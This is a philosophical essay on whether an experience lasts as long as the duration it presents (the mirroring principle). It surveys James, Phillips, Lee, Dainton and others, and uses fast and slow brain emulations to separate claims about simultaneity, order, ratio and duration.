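# Does an experience last as long as what it presents? The mirroring principle and minds run at different speeds

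## The time an experience presents and the time it takes

Philosophers of time-consciousness study how people experience duration, order and change, and how the timing of an experience relates to the timing of what it presents. Suppose a pianist holds a note for two seconds and a listener hears it. The note itself lasts two seconds. It also seems to the listener to last for some length of time, and philosophers can call this apparent length the *presented duration*. Finally, the listener's hearing of the note is an event with a beginning and an end, so it takes time too.

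In ordinary listening these three durations agree so closely that nobody needs separate names for them, but in experiments the presented duration can differ from the note's. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James collected experiments from the first psychological laboratories in which a short interval filled with clicks seemed longer than an empty interval of the same length, and an interval sounded shorter just after a long one.

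The duration of the hearing is harder to determine. It is distinct from the delay between the note and the hearing. The ear and brain need time to pass a signal on, so the hearing may start a fraction of a second late and still last exactly two seconds. It is also distinct from the length the listener later reports for the note. Hoerl (2026), in *Time Perception*, describes studies of "retrospective timing", in which people learn only after an interval has ended that they must judge its length. Psychologists think that they infer an answer from other information, such as how much change they remember. Such a judgement can be a poor guide even to how long the interval seemed at the time, let alone to how long the experience took.

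According to the mirroring principle, an experience itself has whatever temporal properties it presents its objects as having. If a note seems to last two seconds, then the hearing of it lasts two seconds. If a knock seems to come before a ring, then the hearing of the knock comes before the hearing of the ring. Phillips (2014), in *The Temporal Structure of Experience*, defends the principle as part of what he calls the naive view. He adds that the match holds because, when perception goes well, experience inherits its timing from the events perceived. In an illusion, the experience matches the apparent timing, so a 1.8-second note that seemed to last two seconds would require a two-second hearing.

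Phillips grants that anyone who holds the naive view must accept that if you experience an event as lasting two seconds, your experience lasts two seconds. But he doubts that experience ever presents durations in absolute units. On his view, one note can sound longer than another without sounding two seconds long. He therefore bases his case on succession, order, simultaneity and relative duration. The principle combines several claims, and some could be true even if others are false.

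### Helmholtz against James

The idea that time is a special case goes back at least to the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz. In *The Facts of Perception* (1878), he held that sensations are signs of outer things, not images of them. An image has to resemble its object in some respect, while a sign only has to be called up consistently by the same object under the same conditions. The eye registers certain vibrations as light and the skin registers the same vibrations as heat, so neither sensation can be a likeness of its cause. Helmholtz made an exception for time. In a passage that James quotes, he argued that perceptions take place in time just as events do, so the time-relations among perceptions can be "a true copy" of those among events. For example, the sensation of thunder follows the sensation of lightning just as the sound reaches the observer after the light.

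James admitted the appeal of this but called it "unfortunately too crude". His objection has become a slogan: "A succession of feelings, in and of itself, is not a feeling of succession." When one idea gives way to another, neither contains the fact that one came after the other. Something further has to bring them together, and James found it in the brain. He thought that at any instant the fading traces of the last few seconds of stimulation overlap with the activity that has just begun, and that the amount of overlap determines how much time seems to have passed. He concluded that if God made a man whose brain already contained such traces, the man would feel at the first instant of his life that he had existed for some little while. His experience would present an appreciable duration, though it had so far taken no time.

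The slogan is consistent with the mirroring principle, although people often cite it as if it refuted Helmholtz's whole picture. According to the slogan, a succession of experiences is not enough for an experience of succession, while the mirroring principle is the claim that whenever there is an experience of succession, there is also a succession within the experience. The principle conflicts instead with James's further view that a person who knows something as past must know it together with what is present, and during the present moment.

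In 1984 the philosopher Izchak Miller named that view the principle of simultaneous awareness. As Phillips formulates it, anyone who is aware of a succession or a duration must be aware of it at some one moment. If this is right, it counts against the mirroring principle, because a listener could take in a stretch of the note at a moment, which is shorter than the stretch. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* (2010), by Barry Dainton, shows why someone might accept simultaneous awareness. Five people stand in a row beside a tennis match with their eyes shut, and each in turn opens them for an instant. Nobody sees the ball move, even though there are five glimpses in succession. For anyone to see movement, the glimpses have to belong together in one experience. The dispute is over whether "together" has to mean "at one moment". Miller also described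 a rival idea, the principle of presentational concurrence, on which the thing presented and the act of presenting it fill the same interval. Dainton finds this idea initially more plausible than simultaneous awareness.

Some philosophers who confined awareness to a moment drew drastic conclusions. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid concluded that the senses cannot observe motion without help from memory. In the twentieth century, H. A. Prichard reasoned that part of any sound is already over when we hear it, so hearing a sound seems impossible. Phillips, in *Perceiving Temporal Properties*, takes such results as a reason to reexamine the premise. He argues that the principle of simultaneous awareness is false, and that how anyone could perceive change is a puzzle only for people who assume it.

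### Three models of temporal experience

Much of the debate concerns the *specious present*, a term James took from E. R. Clay for the short stretch of time that seems present as a whole. For example, all the notes in a bar of a song may seem present. Estimates of its length differ widely. James put its core at a dozen seconds or less, Hoerl reports proposals of two to three seconds, and Phillips gives Dainton's figure of about half a second.

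Defenders of the *cinematic model* hold that a stream of consciousness consists of momentary, motionless states, like the stills of a film. On their view, nobody strictly perceives change, and people become aware of it through memory.

Defenders of the *retentional model* also hold that each experience is momentary, or nearly so, but they think it presents a stretch of time, including what has just happened. They count this awareness of the immediate past as part of perceiving, unlike ordinary memory, which is a separate mental state.

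Defenders of the *extensional model* hold that an experience of change unfolds over time, with parts that match the parts of the change. On this view, hearing half a second of a melody takes half a second, and the experience needs no backward-looking element.

The extensional model fits the mirroring principle most easily. A cinematic theorist can also accept the principle with little difficulty, since a still presents no change or duration for the experience to mirror. The retentional model conflicts with the principle because it says that a momentary state presents an extended stretch of time. Hoerl's *A Succession of Feelings, in and of Itself* separates three arguments that philosophers have conflated under James's slogan: an individuation argument, a unity argument and a causal argument. Philosophers often use versions of the unity and causal arguments against the extensional model.

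Philosophers use the word "cinematic" for two nearly opposite views. Dainton and Hoerl use it for the snapshot model just described, on which we do not perceive change at all. Geoffrey Lee, in a 2007 paper that Phillips discusses, used "cinematic view" for the idea that experience presents time through its own temporal layout, much as a film shows one event before another by showing it earlier. On this view, which Lee rejected, we do perceive change, and the order and length of the experience explain that perception. Phillips holds neither view. He agrees that the temporal structure of an experience matches that of what it presents, but he explains the match by the timing of the events perceived.

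If the specious present is about half a second long, no single specious present contains the whole two-second note on either the retentional or the extensional model. The listener hears the note through a series of experiences that takes about two seconds. A retentional theorist can therefore agree that, in a normal human being, hearing the whole note takes about as long as the note seems to last. The remaining dispute is whether the two durations have to match, as they would if the mirroring principle were true, or match only because of the speed at which human brains happen to work.

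### Minds at other speeds

In a human brain that pace varies too little to settle the question, but thinkers imagined other paces long before computers existed. James reported calculations by the naturalist Karl Ernst von Baer about a being that could note 10,000 events in a second, where a human notes barely ten. If its life held as many impressions as a human life, it would live for less than a month. It would never know a change of season, and would have to infer that animals were moving because their movements would be too slow to see. James thought it rash to deny that something like this might be true of some animals.

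A computer makes the idea exact. An *emulation* is a detailed simulation of a particular brain on a computer, and the argument assumes that such a simulation would be conscious. The vocabulary that follows is a stipulation and the arithmetic is original; neither comes from the philosophers above. *Clock time* is the time that an ordinary clock beside the computer measures. *Simulated time* is the time that passes inside the simulation. The computer advances the simulated brain in small steps, each of which represents a short interval of brain activity, so simulated time is the number of steps multiplied by the interval that each step represents:

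S = n × d

Here S is simulated time, n is the number of steps and d is the interval per step. The *speed factor*, r, is the number of seconds of simulated time the computer completes per second of clock time. If the computer runs at a steady rate and takes clock time T, then r = S / T. An emulation with r = 10 runs ten times as fast as the brain it copies, one with r = 1/10 runs a tenth as fast, and a paused emulation has r = 0.

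Suppose that an emulated listener hears an emulated piano, and that the note fills two seconds of simulated time. The computer could run this episode in several ways:

| Run | Interval per step | Steps in the episode | Steps per clock second | Clock time | Speed factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 0.1 ms | 20,000 | 10,000 | 2 s | 1 |
| Fast | 0.1 ms | 20,000 | 100,000 | 0.2 s | 10 |
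| Slow | 0.1 ms | 20,000 | 1,000 | 20 s | 1/10 |
| Fast, with finer steps | 0.05 ms | 40,000 | 100,000 | 0.4 s | 5 |

*Step-indexed subjective time* is the view that how long an experience seems depends on how much simulated time the computer has computed, regardless of how much clock time that took. On this view, the note seems equally long in all four runs because each contains two seconds of simulated time.

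The last row of the table is there to show that the number of steps is not what counts, though the name could suggest otherwise. Halving the interval that each step represents doubles the number of steps but leaves the simulated episode the same length. If the apparent length of the note depended only on the number of steps, the note would seem twice as long in the run with finer steps as in the other three. But engineers choose smaller steps to reduce error in the calculation. Apart from that small gain in accuracy, every simulated neuron goes through the same activity, and the emulated listener gives the same answer when someone inside the simulation asks how long the note lasted. Someone who thinks the number of steps determines the apparent length would have to say that choosing smaller steps doubled the length of the experience without changing anything else about it.

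The time each step represents also depends on how the simulated process compares with the real one, not on the figure a programmer enters in the settings. If a neuron's voltage takes ten milliseconds to settle in the brain and its simulated counterpart takes 100 steps, each step represents a tenth of a millisecond.

In the fast run, hearing the note takes 0.2 seconds of clock time. On the step-indexed view, the note seems to the emulated listener to last two seconds. According to the mirroring principle, an experience of a note as lasting two seconds itself lasts two seconds. If "lasts" means clock time, these three claims cannot all be true.

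Two questions remain. What does each claim of the mirroring principle imply about the experience of an emulation that runs fast, slowly, unevenly or with a pause in the middle? Must anyone who believes in step-indexed subjective time reject the principle? If so, does rejecting it establish that subjective time is measured by computation?

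## Four claims inside the mirroring principle

The step-indexed view conflicts with the mirroring principle's claim about duration, but not necessarily with its claim about order. Someone who thinks that a fast emulation hears a two-second note in 0.2 seconds can still believe that when a knock seems to come before a ring, the hearing of the knock comes first.

Phillips states the principle as a schema covering any temporal property that experience presents, so each kind of temporal property yields its own claim.

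The notation and the worked example are original to this report. For any event A, D(A) is the presented duration of A, and d(A) is the clock duration of the experience of A. P(A) is the presented onset, the point at which A seems to begin, and t(A) is the actual onset, the clock time at which the experience of A begins. An event can be as brief as the beginning or the end of a note. The plain d in the emulation arithmetic is a different quantity, the interval per simulated step.

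| Claim | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneity mirroring | If A and B seem to begin together, the experiences of A and B begin together | If P(A) = P(B), then t(A) = t(B) |
| Order mirroring | If A seems to begin before B, the experience of A begins before the experience of B | If P(A) < P(B), then t(A) < t(B) |
| Ratio mirroring | If A seems twice as long as B, the experience of A lasts twice as long as the experience of B, and likewise for other ratios | d(A) / d(B) = D(A) / D(B) |
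| Duration mirroring | If A seems to last two seconds, the experience of A lasts two seconds, and likewise for other lengths | d(A) = D(A) |

Suppose a listener hears a C and then a G. The C seems to last one second, the G seems to last two, and the G seems to begin at the moment the C ends. Simultaneity mirroring implies that the hearing of the C ends as the hearing of the G begins. Order mirroring implies that the hearing of the C begins before the hearing of the G. Ratio mirroring implies that the G takes twice as long to hear as the C, which would be true whether the two hearings took one and two seconds or one and two minutes. Only duration mirroring implies that they take one second and two seconds.

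The hearing of this melody could, in principle, occupy the clock in many ways. Five of them separate the claims:

| Timing of the hearing | Simultaneity | Order | Ratio | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C for 1 s, then at once G for 2 s | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| C for 0.1 s, then at once G for 0.2 s | holds | holds | holds | fails |
| C for 1.5 s, then at once G for 1.5 s | holds | holds | fails | fails |
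| C for 1 s, a gap of 0.5 s, then G for 2 s | fails | holds | holds | holds |
| G for 2 s, then at once C for 1 s | fails | fails | holds | holds |

Duration mirroring entails ratio mirroring. If d(C) = D(C) and d(G) = D(G), dividing one equation by the other gives the ratio claim. Ratio mirroring does not entail duration mirroring, as the tenfold-compressed hearing in the table illustrates. Ratio mirroring amounts to d(A) = k × D(A), where k is the same for all the events compared. Duration mirroring adds that k = 1.

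Order mirroring and ratio mirroring are independent. A listener who spent 1.5 seconds hearing each note would preserve the order but not the ratio. A listener who somehow heard the G first, while the C seemed to come first, would preserve the ratio and even the durations, but not the order. So duration mirroring does not entail order mirroring either.

These two claims about length cover the notes but not the silences between them. Extending them to gaps would give us simultaneity mirroring, because a gap that seems to have no length would have to have none. Order mirroring would still not follow, because running the whole hearing backwards, from the end of the G to the beginning of the C, would leave the length of every note and gap unchanged.

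If experience presents one note as longer than another but not how many times longer, the schema yields only the claim that the longer-seeming event takes longer to experience, which is weaker than ratio mirroring. In his own example, Phillips asks only whether the experience of one knock at the door lasted longer or shorter than the experience of the next. Experiences lasting 1.4 seconds for the C and 1.6 for the G would satisfy the weaker claim but violate ratio mirroring.

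Evidence probably doesn't bear equally on all of these claims. Viera (2019), in *The Fragmentary Model of Temporal Experience and the Mirroring Constraint*, argues that temporal experience is a set of distinct capacities rather than a single phenomenon, and that only some of the mechanisms behind them preserve mirroring. If so, a counterexample to one claim leaves open whether the others are true.

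### Lee's versions

Geoffrey Lee distinguishes the claims differently. In *Temporal Experience and the Temporal Structure of Experience* (2014), he assesses three ideas that he finds introspectively plausible but wrong. The first is that temporal experiences are extended processes. The second is that their internal structure in some way mirrors the structure of the apparent events they present. The third is that experience in some way represents time by means of time itself. Lee instead defends an atomic view, on which a temporal experience has no temporal structure of this kind.

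The process claim is easy to confuse with the claim that experiences take time, which Lee accepts. As Connolly, Arsenault and colleagues summarise his argument in their report on a 2013 workshop at the University of Toronto, a physicalist about consciousness should hold that an experience has the same timing as its neural realizer, the brain activity that constitutes it. Since that activity is spread over time, so is the experience. But an experience can be spread over time without having shorter experiences as parts. Suppose the two notes are very quick, and hearing the pair consists of a tenth of a second of brain activity. On a process view, some part of that activity is a hearing of the C alone, whereas on the atomic view no part is.

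Because the process claim concerns only the existence of parts, it leaves their arrangement open. Ying, in *Indirect Retentionalism*, gives an account of three mirroring theses that Lee formulates, and they rank by how much arrangement they add:

- *Structural Mirroring*: distinct stages of what the experience presents correspond to distinct stages of the experience.
- *Topological Mirroring*: the stages also come in the matching order.
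- *Metrical Mirroring*: the stages match in both order and duration.

Each thesis entails the ones above it in the list. This is consistent with the independence of order and duration in the table, because Lee's metrical thesis includes order, whereas duration mirroring concerns only length. All five timings of the C and G satisfy Structural Mirroring, because each has a separate hearing for each note. In four of them, the hearings occur in the same order as the notes. Only the timing with a one-second hearing followed immediately by a two-second hearing matches the melody completely.

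Phillips mainly defends the mirroring of order and relative duration, which falls between the topological and metrical theses. If hearing compressed every duration by the same factor, it would satisfy this combination but violate Metrical Mirroring. Ying also mentions an even weaker intuition, that our experiences seem to us to extend in time as outer events do. Someone could accept this and still hold that the appearance is mistaken.

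Ying states the three theses as a match with "external events". Lee writes of "apparent events", which differ from external events in illusions. Phillips and Lee are arguing about the match with apparent events.

### Where defenders limit the match

Phillips limits the principle to temporal properties that experience presents as such. If two clicks a thousandth of a second apart sound like one click, the principle does not imply that the hearing contains two episodes that far apart. More generally, he says, experience does not inherit temporal detail too fine for perceivers to discriminate. Similarly, if the G sounds about twice as long as the C, and no more definite than that, hearing the G has to take only about twice as long as hearing the C, so a ratio of 1.95 would not refute the principle.

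Failing to present two clicks as successive is different from presenting them as simultaneous. If the listener hears the clicks as simultaneous, simultaneity mirroring applies and the experiences of them must also be simultaneous. If the experience leaves the matter open, the principle implies nothing about the timing of the experiences. A listener may also be able to tell that two clicks were not simultaneous but not which came first. The experience then presents succession without order, and the principle would imply that the two experiences begin at different times, but not which begins first.

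Under the principle, the timing of an experience matches the apparent timing of what it presents, so showing that people misjudge the order or length of stimuli is not enough to refute it. An experimenter also needs to know when the experiences themselves occurred, which is much harder to establish.

A constant delay between events and the experience of them is compatible with all four claims, because it shifts the whole experience without changing the length or order of its parts. Arstila, in *The Time of Experience and the Experience of Time*, distinguishes the question of how the experienced time of events relates to their objective time from the question of how the apparent temporal structure of experience comes about. A constant delay is relevant to the first question.

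An uneven lag, unlike a constant one, changes how long an experience lasts. Suppose that the beginning of a one-second C reaches awareness after 100 milliseconds and its end after 300. The hearing of the C then lasts 1.2 seconds, so if duration mirroring is true, the C has to seem to last 1.2 seconds rather than one. Defenders can therefore allow any constant delay, but they have to say that variations in the delay affect how long things seem to last.

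The last limit concerns how far the match extends, which Phillips explains by comparing experience with film. Within a scene, he suggests, time on the screen arguably matches time in the story, but a cut between scenes can skip a year. He concludes that experience must match its objects in structure "at least within unified stretches of experience". If someone hears a clock strike midnight, sleeps without dreaming and wakes to hear it strike seven, the two chimes may seem close together. No single stretch of experience contains both chimes, so the mismatch is not a counterexample to the principle.

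It is unclear how long a unified stretch can be. Phillips, following Dainton, takes the fundamental units of experience to be about half a second long. But film scenes usually last much longer, and his "at least" allows a match over longer periods. If the limit is half a second, the C and G are too long for the principle to cover directly, but a pair of notes lasting 0.1 and 0.2 seconds would illustrate the same claims.

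If mirroring is restricted to single stretches, the factor k in ratio mirroring has to stay constant only within each stretch. It could be 1 in one stretch and 0.5 in the next, and every comparison within a stretch would still come out right. Phillips does not draw this consequence.

The parts of an experience that match parts of the event also cannot be shorter than what the perceiver can tell apart. As Viera points out, extensionalists need not think that experience divides into arbitrarily short parts. Phillips gives the example of a batsman who watches a ball travel the length of the wicket in half a second. In a tiny fraction of that time the ball moves a distance too small for the batsman to see, so he has no separate experience of that movement. He is still seeing the ball continue on its way, because that moment belongs to a longer experience of the whole flight.

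### Seconds and ratios

Phillips accepts duration mirroring as a conditional but denies that experience presents absolute durations. These positions are consistent because a conditional can be true even if its "if" clause is never satisfied. A listener who hears the G only as longer than the C may still judge correctly afterwards that the G lasted two seconds.

If experience presents only ratios, duration mirroring adds nothing to ratio mirroring that could be false. The figures "one second" and "two seconds" for D(C) and D(G) are then partly arbitrary. Ten and twenty would describe the same experience equally well, because they have the same ratio. Suppose the two hearings take 0.1 and 0.2 seconds on the clock. We can choose 0.1 and 0.2 as our figures for the presented durations, and duration mirroring comes out true. We could do the same for hearings of one and two minutes. Whenever ratio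 mirroring holds, some choice of figures will satisfy duration mirroring.

Someone who thinks experience does present absolute lengths cannot make this move. If the C seems to last one second, and "one second" means what an ordinary clock measures, then an experience of it that lasts 0.1 seconds violates the principle. Much of the apparent conflict between the mirroring principle and fast emulations depends on whether experience presents seconds or only comparisons, which the principle leaves open.

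### Three explanations of the match

People who agree that the timing of experience matches apparent timing can disagree about why. The most modest position is that the match is only a correlation, which could fail in a brain that worked at a different speed. Connolly and colleagues observe that a retentional theorist can accept that experiences are extended in time but deny that they must be extended to present extended events.

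On the naive view, the hearing of the G lasts longer than the hearing of the C because the G lasts longer. This explanation fits accurate perception best. If the two notes are equally long and the G merely seems longer, the notes can't explain why the hearing of one would last longer than the hearing of the other. Phillips still claims that the hearing of the G lasts longer in such a case, and says it is *as if* the experience had taken in the structure of the events.

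Physicalists have a further reason to ask how the naive explanation works. Viera finds it plausible that an experience gets its timing from the physical process that realizes it. Phillips says that it gets its timing, in part, from the events perceived. Both can be right only if the events set the pace of the relevant brain process. For a physicalist, the naive view therefore includes a substantial claim about the brain. If the G seems to last twice as long as the C, for example, the brain activity that constitutes hearing the G must last twice as long as the activity that constitutes hearing the C.

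The strongest position reverses the direction of explanation and holds that the G seems longer *because* hearing it takes longer. This is Lee's "cinematic view". Jeong, in *Representing or/and experiencing time in audition*, attributes to extensionalists in general the similar idea that we feel succession because awareness directly mirrors the temporal structure of what it represents within a single specious present. The position handles illusions more easily than the naive view, since a longer hearing is enough to make the note seem longer, however long the note actually was. It also makes the firmer prediction that if hearing the C took twice as long and hearing the G took the same time as before, the C would seem longer relative to the G.

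Connolly and colleagues describe a minimal version of extensionalism, which explains less than stronger versions but still claims more than the correlation theorist does. It holds that an experience must be extended in time to present anything extended in time. Hearing a melody as a melody would then have to take some time, but no particular amount. Hearings of three seconds and 0.3 seconds would both meet the condition.

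Opponents doubt that representing time requires any of this. Chuard (2022), in *Visual Asynchrony & Temporally Extended Contents*, sets out their view with an analogy from belief. Someone can believe that the French Revolution lasted twenty-five years without the belief lasting twenty-five years, and on this view a perceptual experience can likewise represent a duration without lasting that long.

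Viera adds an example in which two devices carry the same temporal information in different ways. Susan must track two events she cannot observe. One device plays a tone for each event, in the same order and with the same spacing as the events. The other has two lights. The colour of one indicates which event came first, and the shade of the other, from yellow to red, indicates the length of the delay. Susan does equally well with either device, and an onlooker could not tell from her behaviour which one she was using.

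## Introspective arguments for the principle and the replies

The main philosophical argument for the mirroring principle starts from a difference between time and properties such as colour. An experience of a green tree is not green, but it takes time, just as the tree's swaying does. Phillips cites Rudolf Carnap, who observed that mental and physical things both have temporal properties, although mental things have no colour or position in space. He also cites D. H. Mellor, who held that "perceptions of temporal order need temporally ordered perceptions". Phillips thinks this difference raises the question of how the timing of an experience relates to the timing of what it presents, while no such question arises for colour. He considers mirroring the natural answer, because people who reflect on their own experience find any other answer incoherent.

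### The traffic light and the two knocks

A driver who sees a traffic light change from amber to red can say at once that her experience of the amber light came before her experience of the red one. Someone who hears two knocks at the door can say just as easily whether the experience of the first lasted longer or shorter than the experience of the second. But if asked which of two visual experiences was itself redder, or squarer, we reject the question. Phillips concludes that people can know about the timing of their experiences simply by having them.

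Phillips (2009), in *Experience and Time*, also considers people who witness only part of an event. If Ruby leaves *Tosca* before the last act, we can ask how long she listened as well as how long the opera lasted, which shows that we already distinguish the timing of an experience from the timing of its object. But we could rephrase the first question as how much of the opera Ruby heard, which is a question about the opera. Phillips therefore relies on cases in which someone perceives the whole event, such as whistling two notes in quick succession and holding the second.

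In his paper on perceiving temporal properties, Phillips sets out an argument in steps. His target there is the view that a momentary experience can present a succession:

1. Experience has a temporal structure of its own. When people reflect on an experience, the only rational way for them to judge its timing is to take it to match the apparent timing of what they perceive. Phillips calls this premise Transparency.
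2. So they will always judge an experience of succession to be successive itself.
3. Experience cannot systematically seem one way to rational reflection and be another way. Phillips calls this premise Seems → Is.
4. So people cannot be systematically wrong when they judge that their experiences of succession are successive.

An opponent who accepts that we make these judgements has to say either that we are mistaken about our own experience or that we have no access to its timing and are really talking about lights and knocks.

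The word "systematically" limits the conclusion. Phillips allows that people can misjudge their experience, and says he needs only the weaker claim that experience is *sometimes* as it seems. That is enough against his opponents, who think every experience of succession is momentary, but it does not establish the mirroring principle, which is also a claim about every case. Occasional mismatches would refute the principle and leave the argument's conclusion true. Phillips does not draw this consequence.

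The traffic light is also a weak test, because an amber light stays on for seconds and even a retentional theorist can accept the driver's answer. The knocks and the whistled notes are better tests, because two quick sounds can fall within a single specious present.

Phillips adds an argument about memory. In his example, a person comes into existence with an experience of hearing a G follow a C and an E. If a momentary state is enough for that experience, at the next instant the person could hear the G as following only silence, while correctly remembering that a moment ago it seemed to follow two other notes. Phillips doubts that we can make sense of such a life. He says neither argument is decisive without further defence.

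### Hearing a sound only once

John Foster is one of the few philosophers to state the principle outright. He concludes that experience extends over real time in a way that "exactly matches the phenomenal period it presents" (quoted in Phillips 2013, *Perceiving the Passing of Time*). Barry Dainton, who developed Foster's theory, holds that it makes no sense to suppose an act of awareness could take in something that lasts longer than the act.

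Foster thought that every sensation of sound must be a sensation of a period filled with sound. Suppose that each experience is momentary but presents the last half-second. If a new experience occurs every tenth of a second, a single click will appear in about five of them, and if experiences follow one another continuously, it will appear in infinitely many. But we hear the click only once. Foster and Dainton conclude that experiences are extended in time and that neighbouring experiences overlap by sharing parts, so the hearing of the click in one experience is the same event as the hearing of it in the next. Momentary experiences could not share parts unless they occurred at the same moment.

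Michael Tye replies that hearing a tone at two times is different from hearing it *as* occurring at two times. The listener experiences no silence between the two acts of hearing, so it does not seem to her that there were two tones. Phillips accepts that this position is consistent. However, a listener who reflects on her experience will judge that she heard the tone once, and if Tye is right, she will be wrong every time she hears a tone. Tye must therefore reject Transparency or Seems → Is. This makes Foster's argument less independent of the argument from the traffic light than it first appears, because defending it against Tye requires the same premises.

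The overlap theory also leaves open how long experiences last. It gives the hearing of each click one place in the stream of consciousness, but a stream that took a tenth of the usual clock time could contain the same overlaps. Foster's claim of an exact match therefore requires some further reason to think that the stream takes as long as it seems to.

Dainton has a controversial reason for thinking that an experience's duration cannot differ from the duration it presents. He rejects the distinction between an act of awareness and its content, so for him there are not two durations that could differ. Phillips keeps the distinction and thinks that a mismatch is logically coherent, but that acts and contents may still be bound to agree. Foster and Dainton also disagree with Phillips about what experience presents. They believe that we are immediately aware of sense-data, which are mental items,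 while Phillips thinks that we perceive the durations of events around us.

### Content, vehicle and film

Many philosophers suspect that the principle rests on confusing a representation's *content*, which is what it represents, with its *vehicle*, which is the thing that does the representing. The two can have different properties, as when the short word "giant" represents something tall. Geoffrey Lee accuses the view he calls cinematic of this confusion, and Phillips traces the charge to Daniel Dennett, who in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) urged readers to distinguish "time represented" from "time of representing". On Dennett's view, the brain could represent a flash as coming before a bang even if it formed its representation of the bang first. He thinks such mismatches happen only over short timescales.

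Almost everyone accepted the distinction. Phillips counts 28 commentators on the 1992 paper in which Dennett and Marcel Kinsbourne defended it, and finds only one who questioned whether the two times could differ. Yet hardly any of them accepted Dennett and Kinsbourne's theory of consciousness.

Phillips answers that defenders of mirroring distinguish the two times, rather than confusing them, and then make a claim about how they are related. He grants that Dennett has shown that a mismatch is conceivable, but a further argument is needed to show that mismatches are possible for creatures who have experiences. Apart from evidence from perceptual experiments, Dennett relies on comparisons with other kinds of representation, such as novels, letters and pictures.

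Susan Hurley saw no reason to think that representing things as simultaneous requires simultaneous representations, since a representation of something green or round need not itself be green or round. Phillips replies that the comparison fails because experiences take time but are not coloured. The analogy with a novel also fails, because a novel does not unfold in time as an experience does.

This reply removes an objection to the principle but does not support it, because two things can both take time without taking matching amounts of time. Speech is a harder case for Phillips than novels, because a spoken sentence unfolds in time and can still describe events in any order. In "she rang after she knocked", the word for the later event comes first. A defender of mirroring has to say that perception represents time differently from speech.

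Film seems to offer such a way. Dennett uses film as one of his analogies, but Phillips thinks it supports the other side. He cites Kendall Walton, who contrasts photographs, which do not represent movement by moving, with motion pictures, which represent time partly through their own temporal properties. Phillips makes the stronger claim that, within a scene, time on the screen matches the time depicted.

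Films that run backwards look like counterexamples to the principle. In *The Rules of Attraction*, reversed footage of a plane marks a jump back in the story. Phillips distinguishes what the footage depicts from what the story tells. The footage depicts a plane flying backwards from B to A, in the order the images appear, while in the story the plane was at A before it was at B. One can treat slow motion the same way. A slowed shot of a falling cup depicts a slow fall, although the fall in the story is quick. The experience then still matches what the shot depicts, but largely because we decide what a shot depicts by how it looks to a viewer.

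There is reason for caution about the analogy between film and experience, whichever side uses it. A film presents one event before another by showing images in that order to a viewer, who has to experience the succession, but no further viewer watches her experience. If we explain how film depicts succession by appealing to the viewer's experience of succession, we cannot then use film to explain that experience.

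### Whether we have access to the timing of experience

Tye holds that introspection gives us access only to the world as we perceive it. When we try to attend to our experience of the blue of the Pacific, we end up attending to the blue of the water. If the same is true of time, the driver's answer about her experiences was an answer about the lights. Phillips objects that Tye generalises from cases such as colour to every feature of experience. Time may well be an exception, since experiences have temporal properties of their own.

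Phillips agrees with Tye that we learn about the timing of experience by attending to events, but he denies that this prevents us from being aware of the timing of the experience too. According to the Brains Blog's *Symposium on Christoph Hoerl's "Experience and Time"*, he and Matthew Soteriou both think that attending to the timing of an event is also a way of attending to the timing of one's experience of it, although one cannot tell the two apart. Hoerl replies that Phillips and Soteriou are affirming and denying transparency at once.

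This objection carries some weight because Hoerl is an extensionalist himself. In *Transparency, Time, and Perspective*, he grants that if experiences happen when their objects seem to happen, we can attend to when an experience happens by attending to when its objects seem to happen. But a person could learn about her experience in this way only if she already believed that the two times coincide, and introspection alone would give her no reason to believe that. Hoerl thinks extensionalists need a different argument, and suggests that the special relation to the present that perception gives us may be possible only if experience unfolds alongside its objects. In the symposium, the philosopher Aaron Henry adds that the dispute between the two kinds of transparency looks very hard to settle, and that this should lower our confidence in arguments that depend on the version Phillips favours.

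In *Diachronic Unity and Temporal Transparency*, Frischhut argues that Phillips's argument from introspection fails. She points out that its success would be remarkable, because it would rule out a whole cluster of theories of time perception without any experiment. She argues that it is coherent to hold that an experience of change or duration must differ in duration from what it presents. She also explores the possibility that introspection gives us no access at all to how long our experiences last, and suggests that the felt continuity of consciousness may support this idea.

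Anyone who denies that we have access to how long our experiences last owes Phillips an explanation of why we accept questions about which experience lasted longer but reject questions about which was redder. Perhaps the first question has an answer because experiences have durations, whereas they have no colours. It does not follow that we can observe the answer. A child who hears distant thunder will say without hesitation that the thunderclap happened just now, but she has assumed that the sound took no time to arrive, and she may be wrong by several seconds. Similarly, we may answer the question about the knocks by assuming that our hearing of them unfolded at the same pace as the knocks themselves.

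Viera, in *The Fragmentary Model of Temporal Experience and the Mirroring Constraint*, gives a reason to think that we infer the timing of our experience. If we could observe that timing independently, we would expect to find cases in which an experience and the events it presents seemed to have different temporal orders. He knows of no such cases. Phillips would not expect any, because he thinks that we judge the timing of experience by way of events. But if the judgement is an inference, we need a reason to trust it.

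Viera argues that no theory of what gives experiences their content gives a defender of mirroring an independent reason to infer that an experience of succession is itself successive. Some theories explain content by a state's relations to the world. A fuel gauge carries information about a tank because of how the two are connected, and the needle need not resemble the petrol. On such a theory, an experience could present a succession without being successive, like the device with coloured lights that showed Susan which event came first. Other theories explain content by properties of the vehicle, the thing that does the representing. A paint swatch, for example, represents a colour by having it. A theory of this kind would support the inference, but Viera thinks nobody has reason to accept it for time without first assuming that experiences mirror what they present.

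Phillips could answer that Seems → Is does not depend on a theory of content. He supports it by arguing that experience is a matter of how things seem, so if things seem on reflection to seem a certain way, they do seem that way. This works well for the content of an experience. If the second knock seems to have seemed longer, perhaps it did seem longer. But the argument also has to cover how long the *experience* lasted, which is not obviously a fact about how the knock seemed.

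In his thesis, Phillips tries to close this gap by arguing that the timing of an experience is part of what it is like to have it. His main evidence is that we can know this timing just by having the experience, as the examples of the hands and the whistled notes are supposed to show. His opponents dispute that we know it in this way. The examples show that we make these judgements readily and find mirroring natural, but not that the judgements are accurate when events are a fraction of a second apart.

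The weight that naturalness deserves depends partly on method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts Dainton, who thinks a conflict between introspection and accepted science may be a clue to how the science should change, with Lee, who thinks the most powerful considerations concern how the brain processes temporal information. Like Lee, Viera turns to neuroscience.

### From order to seconds

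Even if we trust the judgements, they do not support all four claims equally. The traffic light example supports the claim about order. The claim about simultaneity seems to have similar support, since someone who hears a singer and a pianist begin together will say that the two experiences also began together. The knocks support only the weaker claim about longer and shorter, not ratio mirroring. A listener might also judge that hearing one note took about twice as long as hearing another, but Phillips leaves it open whether we perceive ratios of durations or only which is longer.

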